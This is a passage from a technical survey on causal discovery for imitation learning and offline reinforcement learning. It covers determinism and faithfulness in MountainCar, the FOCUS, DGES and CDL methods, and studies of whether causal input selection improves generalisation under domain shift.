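- Previous action, given position and velocity: if the expert's action is a function of position and velocity, the previous action adds nothing, and the rule drops it.
- Velocity, given position and previous action: the rule keeps velocity if the recording contains steps with the same position and previous action but different velocities, and the expert acts differently in them.
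- Position, given velocity and previous action: the same applies with position and velocity exchanged.

The paper reports only the test given the past, so whether these tests would have succeeded is unknown, but a rough calculation is encouraging. If the expert pushes at every step, left and right equally often, the 0.654 bits in the table mean that the action changes in about 6.5% of steps. Given the previous action, position and velocity together would then carry about 0.35 bits about the present one, or 13 times the estimation error in the table's last row. How much each adds separately depends on the expert. An expert who always pushes in the direction of travel responds only to velocity, so the rule would be right to drop position.

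Besides causal sufficiency, the rule requires that no input is a function of the others. MountainCar violates this requirement if the analyst adds the previous position to the inputs. In the standard simulator, the new position is the previous position plus the new velocity, except at the ends of the track. Any two of these three numbers determine the third, so each is constant given the other two, and the rule discards all three. No other test could identify which of them the expert uses, because an expert who uses the last two positions can produce the same recording as one who uses position and velocity.

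The recording also needs enough variety. If neither the simulator nor the expert adds any randomness, the starting state determines the whole run, so a thousand steps from five runs provide only five independent records.

Conditioning on the present also handles a case where the test given the past fails even without determinism. Suppose the camera shows both a pedestrian and the pedestrian's shadow. When the pedestrian steps out, the shadow appears in the same frame, so it helps predict the braking even if the previous frame is known, and the test given the past keeps it. The rule that conditions on the present drops the shadow, because it adds nothing once the pedestrian is known. De Haan and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that no present variable influences another. Chen and colleagues drop this assumption and look for the action's causes only among the present observations,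 but they still use interventions to find them.

An algorithm can therefore succeed on unfaithful data if it never runs the misleading test. Franquesa Monés and colleagues prove this for their algorithm, GAS, using a linear model in which an arrow joins two variables that are independent given two others. GAS determines that one of these others, a common effect of the pair, comes later, so it leaves that variable out of the conditioning set and finds the right equivalence class. But GAS would probably not help with MountainCar, because it prioritises earlier variables for conditioning.

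### Repairs that keep the independence tests

Spirtes and colleagues describe D-separation (with a capital D), an extension of d-separation that predicts the extra independences determinism creates. A variable that the conditioning set determines is separated from everything else. It also blocks any path on which it is not a collider, as if it were in the conditioning set. According to Li and colleagues, determinism can break faithfulness only in these two ways.

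An analyst who knows that the timer sets the signal can therefore ignore the test of whether signal and braking are independent given the timer. PC then deletes only the edge between timer and braking, and the skeleton is correct. This works because the timer has many values for each signal colour. If each timer value had its own colour, the colour would also determine the timer. The analyst would then also have to ignore the test of timer and braking given the signal, and all three edges would remain.

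If the analyst does not know which variables are deterministic, an algorithm has to detect them. *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (2021) lists several algorithms that do this, including versions of PC with additional tests. These algorithms identify the graph only up to an equivalence class and do not allow for hidden common causes. Li and colleagues add that the algorithms have not been proven to find the right class.

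Günther and colleagues prove their algorithm correct for a setting in which the deterministic relations are known in advance. They combine datasets from several places, such as river catchments, and add a variable that labels the dataset. The label determines every fixed property of a catchment, such as its altitude. The algorithm first tests which properties affect the measured variables, without using the label. It then tests whether the label adds anything to those properties, and then looks for links between the measured variables. The proof holds in the limit of many datasets and, for time series, many time steps. It assumes, among other things, that no hidden property affects both a recorded property and a measured variable. The same approach should work for a robot's goals, since the run number determines the goal. The analyst would test the goal without conditioning on the run number.

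*Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (Ninad, Wahl and colleagues, 2025) treats a group of related variables as one variable with several components. Exact relations within a group then cause no problems, but the tests have to handle many dimensions and the graph doesn't show which component matters. In MountainCar, grouping would not help the test that conditions on the past, because the past as a whole still fixes the present.

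*A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (Marx, Gretton and Mooij, 2020) weakens the faithfulness assumption itself. It proposes 2-adjacency faithfulness, which also allows an arrow between two variables that some set separates. For this, the Markov blanket must contain a third variable such that any two of the three are dependent given the remaining one, whatever else the analyst conditions on.

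The weaker condition covers the earlier example of a robot that turns left when exactly one of two lamps is on. Marx and colleagues modify Grow-Shrink to also consider pairs of variables when it adds to the set. They prove that the modified algorithm finds the Markov blanket under this condition and an assumption about the other parents of the target's effects. It requires more tests, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of variables. *High-Order Markov Blanket Discovery via a k-Order Relaxation of the Faithfulness Assumption* (2026) extends the idea to larger groups of variables.

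2-adjacency faithfulness fails in MountainCar for the same reason that faithfulness does. It requires dependences to remain after conditioning on any further variables, but an observation that the past determines is independent of every other variable once the whole past is known.

### Searching for the sparsest graph

Score-based methods compare whole graphs instead of testing one independence at a time. They reward a graph for fitting the data and penalise it for each edge. Li and colleagues show that an exact search for the best score can handle deterministic relations. The search replaces the faithfulness assumption with the assumption that the true equivalence class has fewer edges than any other class that satisfies the Markov condition.

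Exact search is feasible only for small graphs, so Li and colleagues developed Determinism-aware Greedy Equivalent Search (DGES). It finds the smallest groups of variables with a deterministic relation, builds a graph of all the variables with a faster search, and then runs an exact search on those groups and their neighbours. In simulations, DGES and a full exact search generally recovered the edges between deterministic and other variables better than an earlier adaptation of PC to deterministic systems.

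The guarantee for DGES covers edges between noisy variables and edges connecting them to a deterministic group, but not edges inside a group. It also requires a noisy variable to have fewer direct causes in a group than the group's size minus one. This excludes the timer example, because the timer and the signal form a group of two and the condition would allow braking no direct causes in it. The guarantee does not extend to this case because the graph signal ← timer → braking has as few edges as the true one and also satisfies the Markov condition, since the signal and braking are independent given the timer.

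MountainCar fails the same requirement if the data include the previous position. The previous position, present position and present velocity then form a group in which the action may have at most one cause, but an expert who uses both present position and velocity gives the action two. If the expert is also deterministic, the action is not a noisy variable and the guarantee does not apply.

*causal-learn's DGES*, a documentation page for a Python package, describes an implementation that skips the final exact search by default because it is computationally intensive. Li and colleagues rely on that search to remove redundant edges. The implementation also detects deterministic groups from the covariance matrix, so it can find only linear relations. It could detect how MountainCar's position changes but would probably miss the velocity rule, which involves a cosine.

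### Changing how the demonstrations are recorded

Someone who controls the recording can create the variation that the tests need. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) set the starting state of each run at random. They keep an observed variable only if some part of the starting state is dependent both on that variable and on one of the expert's next few actions, and they mask the rest. This method would mask the brake light, because it is off at the start of every run, before anyone has braked.

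These tests are all unconditional, so it does not matter whether the past determines the present. Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, if the test results are correct, the method never masks a cause of the expert's action. They assume that the expert's rule stays the same over time and that the expert responds only to information about the underlying state. However, the method can keep nuisance variables. If the expert responds to the car's speed, the method also keeps any other observation that reflects the speed.

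Another option is to add noise to the expert's actions, so that the machine sometimes carries out a different action from the one the expert chose. The log still records the expert's choice as the action to imitate. The effects on the tests follow from the examples above.

Adding noise to the expert's actions does not fix the test that conditions on the past. If the past includes the action that the machine carried out, the past still determines the present state. If it includes only the expert's choice, the present state varies given the past, but so do some nuisance variables. Suppose the noise applies the brakes at random. This slows the car and turns on the brake light, and the lower speed affects what the driver does next. The noise is a hidden common cause of the speed and the light, so the light helps to predict the next action given the past, and the test keeps the light as an input.

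Conditioning on the other present inputs, including the speed, removes this dependence, and noise makes that rule more powerful. In the example where the driver brakes exactly when a pedestrian is in the road, the light and the pedestrian disagree in 2% of frames. If noise reverses the braking in a random 10% of frames, they disagree in 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1, or 11.6%. The noise also makes the car brake for no reason in 9% of frames and fail to brake for a pedestrian in 1%, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a road.

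A policy that copies the light would now be wrong in 11.6% of the recorded frames, so noise also makes causal confusion less likely without any independence tests. But noise does not always prevent it. In driving results by Wang and colleagues, cited by de Haan and colleagues, the training data already included perturbations of the expert, and the policy that saw the car's past positions still drove worse than the one that did not.

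## Learning from logged decisions what drives the next state

An analyst can also use independence tests on recorded decisions to learn what the actions do, instead of what the expert was responding to. For each variable in the next state, the analyst uses the tests to look for the current variables and actions that affect it. The analyst can then train a policy in a model that uses only these causes, and the policy may perform better than the expert whose decisions were recorded.

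In reinforcement learning, a policy learns to collect as much reward as possible, usually by trial and error. In offline reinforcement learning, it learns only from a fixed set of recorded steps, each with a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Many offline methods first train a world model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, and then train the policy on simulated runs. *World Models* (2026), a survey, identifies the main difficulty as model errors that can add up quickly outside the recorded situations. The policy may then find high rewards that exist only because the model is wrong.

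*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Causal Structured World Models* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of such an error. A car's speed depends on the pedals, not the wipers, but in recordings from rainy days, cars tend to slow down when the wipers are on. A world model trained on these recordings predicts that the wipers slow the car. A policy trained in this model may turn on the wipers to brake.

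### How FOCUS builds a world model

FOCUS, an early method by Zhu and colleagues, builds a causal world model from one fixed dataset in four steps.

1. Run a kernel test, which can detect nonlinear dependence, on every pair of a current variable or action and a next-state variable.
2. Choose a threshold for the p-values and draw an arrow for every pair at or below it.
3. Give each next-state variable its own copy of the prediction network, with all inputs except its causes set to zero.
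4. Train the policy in this model with MOPO, an existing offline method that reduces the reward wherever the model is uncertain.

Only the world model loses inputs. The policy still sees the whole state.

Because the time order is known, FOCUS needs just one test per pair, or 7 × 6 = 42 tests for a task with six state variables and one action. Time order also helped PC in simulations reported in *Improving Finite Sample Performance of Causal Discovery by Exploiting Temporal Structure* (Bang, Witte and colleagues, 2024). A version of PC that sorts the variables into earlier and later groups was less sensitive to test errors and produced more accurate graphs from limited data.

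A single test per pair works only with the right conditioning set. FOCUS conditions on all the other variables at the current step and none of the others at the next step.

Conditioning on the current variables removes correlations that come from common causes among them. Rain makes drivers turn on the wipers and also makes them slow down. Once we know whether it is raining, the wipers give no further information about the next speed, so FOCUS drops them. This works only if the recording includes whether it is raining.

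The conditioning set excludes next-state variables because they may be colliders. Suppose a robot's warning lamp comes on at the next step if the battery is low now or if the robot hits a wall at the next step. The robot hits a wall in 5% of steps, whether or not the battery is low. Among the steps where the lamp comes on, the chance that the robot hit a wall is 5% if the battery was low and 100% if it was not. Conditioning on the lamp would therefore produce a false arrow from the battery to hitting a wall.

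Under this rule, if a current variable affects one next-state variable only through another, FOCUS draws arrows from the current variable to both. Zhu and colleagues accept the extra arrow because the indirect influence is real.

To set the threshold, FOCUS looks for a gap between small and large p-values instead of using a fixed level such as 5%. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and picks the *p<sub>i</sub>* that maximises

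*p*<sub>*i*+1</sub>/(*i* + 1) − *p<sub>i</sub>*/*i*.

Suppose six tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.002, 0.004, 0.30, 0.55 and 0.90. The widest gap is between 0.55 and 0.90, and a threshold there would keep five arrows. The formula divides each gap by the rank, which gives less weight to gaps among the large p-values, so it picks 0.004 as the threshold and keeps three arrows.

Zhu and colleagues also prove, for linear models, that each spurious input raises an upper bound on the model's prediction error, and raises it more if the spurious variable follows the true cause closely in the data. Their proof uses ridge regression, which penalises large weights. If the true cause has a weight of 1 and the spurious variable almost equals the cause, their formula moves a third of the weight to the spurious variable. The proof assumes that different ways of splitting the weight fit the data equally well,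 which is strictly true only if the spurious variable is an exact function of the cause. It also assumes that the true graph is known, whereas FOCUS has to estimate it.

### Accuracy of the graph and performance of the policy

Zhu and colleagues tested FOCUS on a toy car that steers towards a destination. The state consists of the car's direction, speed, two velocity components and two position coordinates. They designed the task, so they knew the true graph.

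| Method | Share of arrows classified correctly | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| FOCUS | 0.993 | 1 million |
| FOCUS with a linear test | 0.62 | 1 million |
| FOCUS, conditioning on all other variables | 0.65 | 1 million |
| LNCM, adapted from online learning | 0.52 | 10 million |

With 42 possible arrows, 0.993 means less than one mistake per graph on average, while 0.65 means about 15. LNCM, which learns the graph with a neural network, did little better than guessing. These figures count correctly omitted arrows as well as correctly drawn ones, so a graph with no arrows could score fairly high if the true graph is sparse.

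Both changes to FOCUS therefore did great damage. Colliders may not be the only reason conditioning on everything failed. The car's next velocity presumably follows from its current speed and direction. If so, one component of the next velocity and the current direction usually determine the current speed. A test that conditions on both would then find that the speed adds no information, and would delete a true arrow.

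A kernel test on a million records at once would need tables with a trillion entries, so Zhu and colleagues presumably ran the tests on smaller samples. They do not explain how they handled this.

They then trained policies on three kinds of recorded data. "Random" data came from random policies, "Medium" data from a single, partly trained policy, and "Medium-Replay" data from the whole process of training that policy. The second task was Inverted Pendulum, a standard control task in the MuJoCo physics simulator in which a cart balances a pole. The table gives the average return (total reward per run) and its spread. MOPO uses an ordinary world model.

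| Task and data | FOCUS | MOPO | LNCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, Random | 68.1 ± 20.9 | −30.3 ± 49.9 | 9.9 ± 42.5 |
| Car, Medium | −58.9 ± 41.3 | −50.1 ± 34.2 | −5.4 ± 32.5 |
| Car, Medium-Replay | 86.2 ± 18.2 | 46.2 ± 28.1 | 11.4 ± 24.0 |
| Pendulum, Random | 23.5 ± 17.9 | 8.5 ± 6.2 | 13.3 ± 0.9 |
| Pendulum, Medium | 24.9 ± 14.1 | 2.5 ± 0.08 | 3.1 ± 0.7 |
| Pendulum, Medium-Replay | 49.2 ± 19.0 | 43.4 ± 7.7 | 16.3 ± 6.4 |

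FOCUS had the highest average in five of the six rows, although its lead over MOPO in the last row is well within the spread. The pendulum scores are low. The standard version of the task gives one point for each step the pole stays up, for up to 1,000 steps. If Zhu and colleagues used this scoring, the pole fell after about 50 steps even with their best policy.

All three methods failed on the car's Medium data. Zhu and colleagues do not count LNCM's higher score as a success, and they conclude that extremely biased data can make even a causal model fail. The Medium data follow a fixed route from the start to the destination, so of the three datasets they most resemble an expert's demonstrations. When Zhu and colleagues added Medium-Replay data, FOCUS needed only a small amount to perform well, while MOPO needed a large amount.

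The FOCUS experiments used only one MuJoCo task, Inverted Pendulum, because the others leave FOCUS nothing to remove. Each recorded step in MuJoCo covers many small simulation steps with the same action. By the end, an effect on one joint has usually spread to nearly all the others. Almost every current variable is then a cause of almost every next-state variable, and FOCUS becomes the same as MOPO. The method's usefulness therefore depends on the recording interval.

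### Why this is easier than explaining an expert's actions

Data for a world model can include random actions. A random action is an intervention, so no hidden cause can affect both it and the next state. But an expert's action depends on the current state, and the more strictly it does, the harder it is to separate the action's effect on the next state from the current state's effect.

Suppose the next state equals the current state plus the action plus noise with variance 1. If the part of the action unrelated to the state also has variance 1, Fisher's z test needs about 14 independent records to detect the action's effect with 80% power at the 5% level. If that part has variance 0.01, the test needs about 790. If the state completely determines the action, the test can't detect the effect with any number of records.

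Missing information that only the expert had also does less harm when learning what drives the next state than when learning what drives the expert's actions. Suppose a driver brakes on hearing a siren that was not logged. An analyst who wants to know why the driver braked may pick the braking of other cars, because the true cause is not in the data. But an analyst who wants to know what the brakes do can ignore the siren if it affects the car's next speed only through the driver's braking.

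FOCUS also avoids the problem that de Haan and colleagues found in MountainCar, because it conditions on the other current variables and not on past ones. It still fails if the current variables determine one another, and the policy that collected the data can make them do so even if the physics doesn't.

In Zhu and colleagues' example from the car task, the change in the car's north–south position depends on its northward velocity, not its eastward velocity. If the car always drives at the same speed, the squares of the two velocities add up to the same number. At a constant 10 metres per second, an eastward velocity of 6 means that the northward velocity is either 8 or −8. If the car has never driven south, the northward velocity must be 8.

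A world model can then predict the northward movement equally well from either velocity. Suppose it learns to use the eastward one. If the car later slows to 5 metres per second, with an eastward velocity of 3 and a northward velocity of 4, the model's prediction is still based on a speed of 10. It therefore predicts a northward movement of √(100 − 9), or about 9.5 metres per second. The tests cannot correct this error, because neither velocity adds information once the other is known. With recordings at different speeds, one velocity would no longer determine the other.

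### When consecutive steps are not independent records

Standard tests assume that the records are independent, but each step of a run closely resembles the one before. Statisticians have therefore developed tests for time series, and *From Causal Graphs to Markovian States* (Xu, Maasch and Gan, 2026) lists several of them.

The correlation between a series and its own previous value is called autocorrelation. Two unrelated series with high autocorrelation drift slowly, so they often move in the same direction for a while by chance. If the autocorrelations are *a* and *b* and fade geometrically over time, *n* steps carry about as much information on the correlation between the two series as

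*n* · (1 − *ab*)/(1 + *ab*)

independent records. With an autocorrelation of 0.95 in both series, 10,000 steps are worth only about 512 independent records. A test at the 5% level that treats the steps as independent would find a dependence between these unrelated series about 66% of the time.

One remedy is to use only every 50th step together with its successor. This makes the records nearly independent but leaves only 200 of them. Conditioning on the past wastes less data. To test whether *x* affects the next value of *y*, we condition on the current value of *y*. The part of the next value that we still can't predict is new noise, which does not drift. In the example with two unrelated series, the false-alarm rate then returns to about 5%, and the 10,000 steps are almost as informative as 10,000 independent records.

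PCMCI, a version of PC for time series by Jakob Runge and colleagues, builds on this idea. It first runs a search like PC's to find likely parents of each variable among the past values of all variables, including its own. It then tests each possible arrow given the likely parents of both variables. Conditioning on those parents removes most of the drift from both series while keeping the conditioning sets small. PCMCI can also look back more than one time step. In its standard form, it still assumes causal sufficiency and that causal relations stay the same over time.

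FOCUS gets some of the same protection because it conditions on the whole current state, including the current value of the variable it predicts. This protection fails if the record lacks something that persists from step to step, such as a steady wind. The way FOCUS chooses its threshold may also help, since it depends on the gap between p-values and not on their exact size.

### Later methods that use recorded data only

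*Offline model-based reinforcement learning with causal structured world models* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) is a journal version of FOCUS and has the same main conclusions as the original.

*BECAUSE* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2024) also works from one fixed dataset but allows for hidden common causes. Its world model converts the current state and action into one set of learned features and the next state into another. A matrix records which features in the first set affect which in the second. The algorithm uses χ² tests for categorical variables and a fast conditional independence test for continuous ones to fill in this matrix, then updates the features and repeats the tests. To correct for hidden causes of the recorded actions, it weights the matrices from different batches of data by how likely those actions were.

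This correction also assumes that the hidden causes have the same distribution at every time step and that the causal graph is the same in the recorded data as when the policy is used. Lin and colleagues prove a limit on how far the resulting policy can fall short of the best one, but the limit is useful only if the dataset contains enough examples of the states the best policy would reach and the actions it would take. They report better results than existing offline methods across 18 tasks.

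*Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) compares PCMCI with PC on recorded runs of several agents acting together. PCMCI recovered the graph more accurately, and its error fell quickly even with 100 runs in which 25% of the actions were random. Graph accuracy depended on the share of random actions. World models trained only on optimal runs failed in states where an agent had departed from the optimal policy. This is consistent with the failure of FOCUS on the car's Medium data.

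### Methods that collect new data

Other methods use similar tests but let the policy act in the environment while it learns. *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) describes one such method, Causal Dynamics Learning (CDL), which runs one test per possible arrow, given the action and all the other current variables. CDL trains a network to predict each next-state variable with and without a given input, and draws an arrow if leaving out the input makes the predictions worse by more than a set amount. The difference in prediction quality is an estimate of the conditional mutual information.

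Wang and colleagues prove that one test is enough under the Markov condition, faithfulness and several further assumptions. The recorded state must be complete, and variables at the same time step must not affect one another. This rules out redundant measurements, such as a robot arm's joint angles together with the position of its hand.

CDL also chooses inputs for planning by keeping the variables that the robot's actions can change, directly or indirectly, and those that influence these variables. For a robot that opens doors, CDL would keep an obstacle that can block a door but ignore a clock on the wall. *Building Minimal and Reusable Causal State Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) narrows this selection to the variables that matter for a particular task.

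CDL rewards its exploring policy for finding steps that a model with all inputs predicts better than the causal model does, since these may reveal a missing arrow. In a simulated robot task with 552 possible arrows, the graph learned this way was 90.2% accurate after 1.8 million steps, with about 54 errors, compared with 89.1% accuracy with random movements. In a simpler task with coloured objects, random actions were enough to reach 99% to 100% accuracy.

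Random actions work less well if the important events require a long sequence of correct steps. *Generalizing Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Variational Causal Reasoning* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2022) shows this with GRADER, a method that repeatedly acts, adds the new steps to its data, reruns the independence tests and updates its world model. The paper compares GRADER with a version that used only data from a random policy, as in FOCUS, and with one that kept every possible arrow. The table gives the average reward when the test and training goals came from the same distribution.

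| Task | GRADER | Random-policy data only | All arrows kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack objects | 95.6 | 96.8 | 92.9 |
| Unlock a door | 64.2 | 13.8 | 63.8 |
| Cause a simulated car crash | 91.5 | 13.1 | 69.8 |

A random policy rarely picks up the key and then reaches the door, so its data contain little evidence that the key matters. In two of the three tasks, the version with random-policy data did much worse than the one that selected no inputs. Ding and colleagues attribute the low reward to the graph learned from these data. The data may also have been too poor to train the world model well, so arrows missing from the graph may not explain the whole difference.

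A correct graph does not guarantee better learning either. Xu and colleagues assumed that the graph was known and worked out the smallest set of current and past variables that a policy needs. When they gave a deep reinforcement learning algorithm only these variables, performance often did not improve and sometimes got worse. The algorithm did better when it could also choose from a wider set of redundant inputs.

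Several recent methods look for causes without independence tests. *Policy-Guided Causal State Representation for Offline Reinforcement Learning Recommendation* (Wang, Chen and Yao, 2025) uses fixed logs of recommendations to select the parts of the state that affect the reward. *CausalGDP* (2026) learns its graph with NOTEARS, which fits all the arrows together by continuous optimisation. *CausalNav* (2026) collects new data and penalises the strength of every arrow, so that weak ones shrink towards zero. *Learning by Doing* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2024) also collects new data, and infers the direction of arrows from the effects of the policy's interventions.

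Speed is one reason to avoid the tests. *CausalXRL* (2026) estimates causal effects with regression models, which takes on the order of *n*² steps for *n* variables. It reports that test-based methods take on the order of *n*<sup>*k*+2</sup> steps, where *k* is presumably the size of the conditioning sets. That comparison applies to searches like PC's. FOCUS and CDL use the known time order and also need only about *n*² tests, although each test must condition on many variables at once.

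Hidden common causes remain a problem whether or not a method uses conditional independence tests. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026), an overview of the field, assumes causal sufficiency, meaning that no hidden variable is a common cause of two or more measured ones. For camera images, it proposes first learning meaningful variables and then looking for a causal graph among them.

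## How policies and predictors with causal inputs perform under changed conditions

The main theoretical argument for using only causes as inputs concerns the worst case. Suppose a model predicts an outcome *Y*, the data contain every parent of *Y*, and conditions change only through interventions on the inputs, so the parents still produce *Y* in the same way. A predictor that reproduces this mechanism has the same error after any intervention. A predictor that also gives weight to another variable can be badly wrong if an intervention sets that variable to an extreme value. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, state the result formally. The error of the causal predictor under the new conditions is at most

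min<sub>*f*</sub> max<sub>*Q*</sub> E<sub>*Q*</sub>[loss(*Y*, *f*(inputs))],

where *f* ranges over all predictors and *Q* over all distributions that interventions on the inputs can produce. So no other predictor has a smaller worst-case error.

But the causal predictor is not always the best under a mild change. Suppose a doctor predicts the severity of an illness. Severity equals a risk factor plus noise, and a symptom equals severity plus measurement noise. The risk factor and both noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The best prediction from the risk factor alone is the risk factor itself, and the best prediction from the risk factor and the symptom is their average.

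| Change after training | Mean squared error, risk factor only | Mean squared error, both inputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.5 |
| Any change in the risk factor | 1 | 0.5 |
| Measurement noise has variance 2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Measurement noise has variance 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Measurement noise has variance 9 | 1 | 2.5 |

Dropping the symptom as an input reduces the doctor's error only if the variance of the measurement noise more than triples. But if a drug fixes the symptom at a value *m*, the error with both inputs is 1.25 + *m*²/4, which has no upper limit. Nastl and Hardt also found in simulations that causal inputs gave the best accuracy only after a strong shift. They accept the theory but doubt that its assumptions hold in ordinary datasets.

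### Sixteen prediction tasks

Nastl and Hardt used 16 classification tasks based on tabular data about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset covers several domains, and models are tested on a domain that was not in their training data. In the income task, for example, the new domain is New England, and the training data come from the rest of the United States. In the unemployment task, the new domain is people without a high school diploma.

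Nobody knows the true causal graphs of these data, so Nastl and Hardt sorted the features by hand, using published research and advice from a medical practitioner. They call a feature "causal" if it almost certainly affects the target and it is hard to argue that the target affects it. The "arguably causal" features include the causal ones, those that affect the target but may also be affected by it, and those that only plausibly affect the target. A feature is "anti-causal" if the target almost certainly affects it. Of the 25 features in the diabetes task, four are causal: sex, education, marital status and former smoking. Obesity and diet are arguably causal, while high blood pressure and heart disease are anti-causal.

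They trained about 42,000 models for the main results, including tree ensembles and neural networks, and selected the best by accuracy in the training domains.

| Finding | Tasks |
|---|---|
| All features gave the best accuracy in both the training domains and the new one | 16 of 16 |
| Arguably causal features did better than causal features in both | 16 of 16 |
| Models with causal features mostly just predicted the more common label | 7 of 16 |
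| Accuracy fell significantly less in the new domain with all features than with causal ones | 7 of 16 |
| Adding anti-causal features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain | 5 of 5 |

The first two findings hold to within the margin of error, so they include some near-ties. In the sepsis task, for instance, 39 of the 40 features are arguably causal, which leaves little room for a difference. The last row is the most surprising because anti-causal features correspond to the brake light in the driving example.

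The small number of causal features partly explains the results of this comparison. In the hospital mortality task, Nastl and Hardt classify only 5 of 7,491 features as causal, and a model with so little information would do poorly in any domain. They therefore also tested 500 random subsets of the features in each of 14 tasks. In 13 of the tasks, no subset clearly beat the full set.

The exception was the task of predicting whether a student answers a question correctly. Removing the feature that records the tested skill improved accuracy at new schools, even though the skill clearly affects the answer. The mix of skills differs greatly between schools, so the new schools may have tested skills that the model had learned little about. Including a true cause as an input can therefore reduce accuracy when the data are limited.

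### What PC and invariant causal prediction selected

Nastl and Hardt also used the algorithms PC and FCI to choose the inputs for 14 tasks, at a significance level of 1%. They left out the two tasks with 7,491 features because of the computation required. Since the tables contain both categorical and continuous variables, they divided each continuous variable into five bins and used a conditional independence test for categorical data.

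FCI found a cause of the target in only one task, and PC did so in four.

| Task | Causes according to PC | Classification by Nastl and Hardt |
|---|---|---|
| Income | age, weekly hours, occupation, insurance through an employer | age is causal, hours and occupation are arguably causal, insurance is neither |
| Unemployment | occupation, recent work | occupation is arguably causal, recent work is anti-causal |
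| Diabetes | high blood pressure | anti-causal |
| Food stamps | children in the household, public health insurance | children are at least arguably causal, insurance is neither |

In each of the four tasks, PC's list includes at least one feature that Nastl and Hardt do not regard as a cause. For diabetes, PC and FCI both selected only high blood pressure, which is probably an effect. Too little data probably does not explain these mistakes, at least for income and unemployment, where the samples contained more than 100,000 people. Binning can create false edges, and tables about people's lives leave out many common causes. In the ten tasks where PC found no causes, it may have left edges at the target undirected, and features joined to the target by undirected edges do not count as parents.

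Invariant causal prediction (ICP) uses differences between domains instead of conditional independences within one dataset. If no domain changes how the target arises, the target depends on its parents in the same way in every domain. ICP tests for sets of features that have the same relationship with the target in every training domain, and keeps the features that all such sets share. It requires at least two training domains, and six tasks had enough data for it. In four of them, no set of features had a stable relationship with the target, and in the voting task ICP found no causes. In the unemployment task, it selected recent work and the person's relationship to the head of the household.

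ICP's four rejections suggest that the assumptions behind the worst-case guarantee fail in these data. Either the data lack some parents of the target, or the parents affect the target differently in different domains. Nastl and Hardt note that social scientists would expect the second. For example, smaller classes improved teaching results in Tennessee but did much less in California.

None of the feature sets that the algorithms selected did better than the arguably causal features, or than all features together. Five machine learning methods that look for stable relationships across domains without selecting individual features also did no better than the arguably causal features.

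### Hidden causes and their stand-ins

One explanation for these results is that many causes are missing from the tables and that other features stand in for them. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, use an example with a recorded cause *C*<sub>2</sub>, a hidden cause *C*<sub>1</sub> and a third variable *X* that depends on both:

*Y* = *C*<sub>1</sub> + *C*<sub>2</sub> + noise, *X* = *C*<sub>1</sub> − *C*<sub>2</sub> + noise.

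The two causes and the two noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. *X* doesn't affect *Y*, but it carries information about the hidden cause. The table gives the errors, calculated from these equations, of predictors trained before any change.

| Change after training | Mean squared error with *C*<sub>2</sub> | Mean squared error with *C*<sub>2</sub> and *X* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.5 |
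| Mean of the hidden cause rises by 2 | 6 | 2.5 |
| Extra noise in *X* with variance 4 | 2 | 2.5 |
| *X* reads 2 too high | 2 | 2.5 |

The predictor that uses only the recorded cause is no longer safe in the worst case, because a change in the hidden cause affects it most. *X* plays the same role as the other car's braking in the example with the missed pedestrian.

Zuo and Wang propose choosing the inputs separately for each new environment. Their algorithm learns from several training environments which features of the input data indicate that *X* has become unreliable. In the example, the extra noise raises the variance of *X* from 3 to 7, which can be detected without outcome data. But the algorithm can't always identify what has changed. The mean of *X* rises by 2 in both the second and the last row of the table, yet keeping *X* is right in one case and wrong in the other. On census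 income data, the algorithm improved predictions only slightly.

Zuo and Wang also cite an argument by Salaudeen and colleagues that many benchmarks favour models that use all features, because the benchmarks' domains differ in ways that leave misleading correlations intact. Nastl and Hardt make the related point that if the domains contain the same kinds of people in different proportions, the best predictor from all features in one domain is also the best in the others.

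In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) give two reasons why causal methods often perform worse than ordinary training. Analysts usually can't tell from the available domains which features have a stable relationship with the outcome, and even when they can, those features may predict it poorly. The researchers then examine when causal knowledge helps an analyst who has plenty of old data and a few labelled records from the new domain.

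In one example from Kostin and colleagues, a model predicts skin cancer in a population with a different skin tone. The causal graph is known, but the relationship between one symptom and the disease may have changed. The analyst can train one model on the causes and another on the causes and that symptom, then use records from the new population to choose between them. For linear regression, Kostin and colleagues prove that this choice takes on the order of log(*M*)/Δ new records, where *M* is the number of candidate models and Δ is the difference in error between the best candidate and the others. No method can reliably do it with far fewer. A large shift makes Δ large and reduces the number of records needed, so causal knowledge is most useful when conditions change a lot.

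### Finding a policy's inputs by running it

In all of these prediction tasks, the model's output does not affect its inputs. Predicting that someone has diabetes, for example, doesn't change their blood pressure. But a policy that brakes when the brake light is on strongly shifts the variable it relies on, so the results of Nastl and Hardt are weak evidence about cloned policies.

The most direct evidence comes from the experiments of de Haan and colleagues, whose single network can act as the policy for any subset of the inputs. To find the best subset with rewards, they give each input a weight and repeat three steps:

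1. Draw a subset at random, including inputs with higher weights more often.
2. Run the policy with this subset for one episode and record the total reward.
3. Refit the weights to all the results so far by linear regression.

At the end, the search keeps the inputs with positive weights. Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, has 14 inputs and therefore 16,384 possible subsets of inputs, but the search estimates only 14 weights and a constant.

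When the method queries the expert instead, it runs a mixture of the policies to find situations to ask about, then looks for the subset of inputs whose policy agrees best with the expert's answers.

In MountainCar and Hopper, the nuisance variable was the previous action. The reward-based search and expert queries both identified the true causes in each task. After tens of episodes, the reward-based search approached the performance of a policy without the previous action as an input, but expert queries closed only part of the gap in reward.

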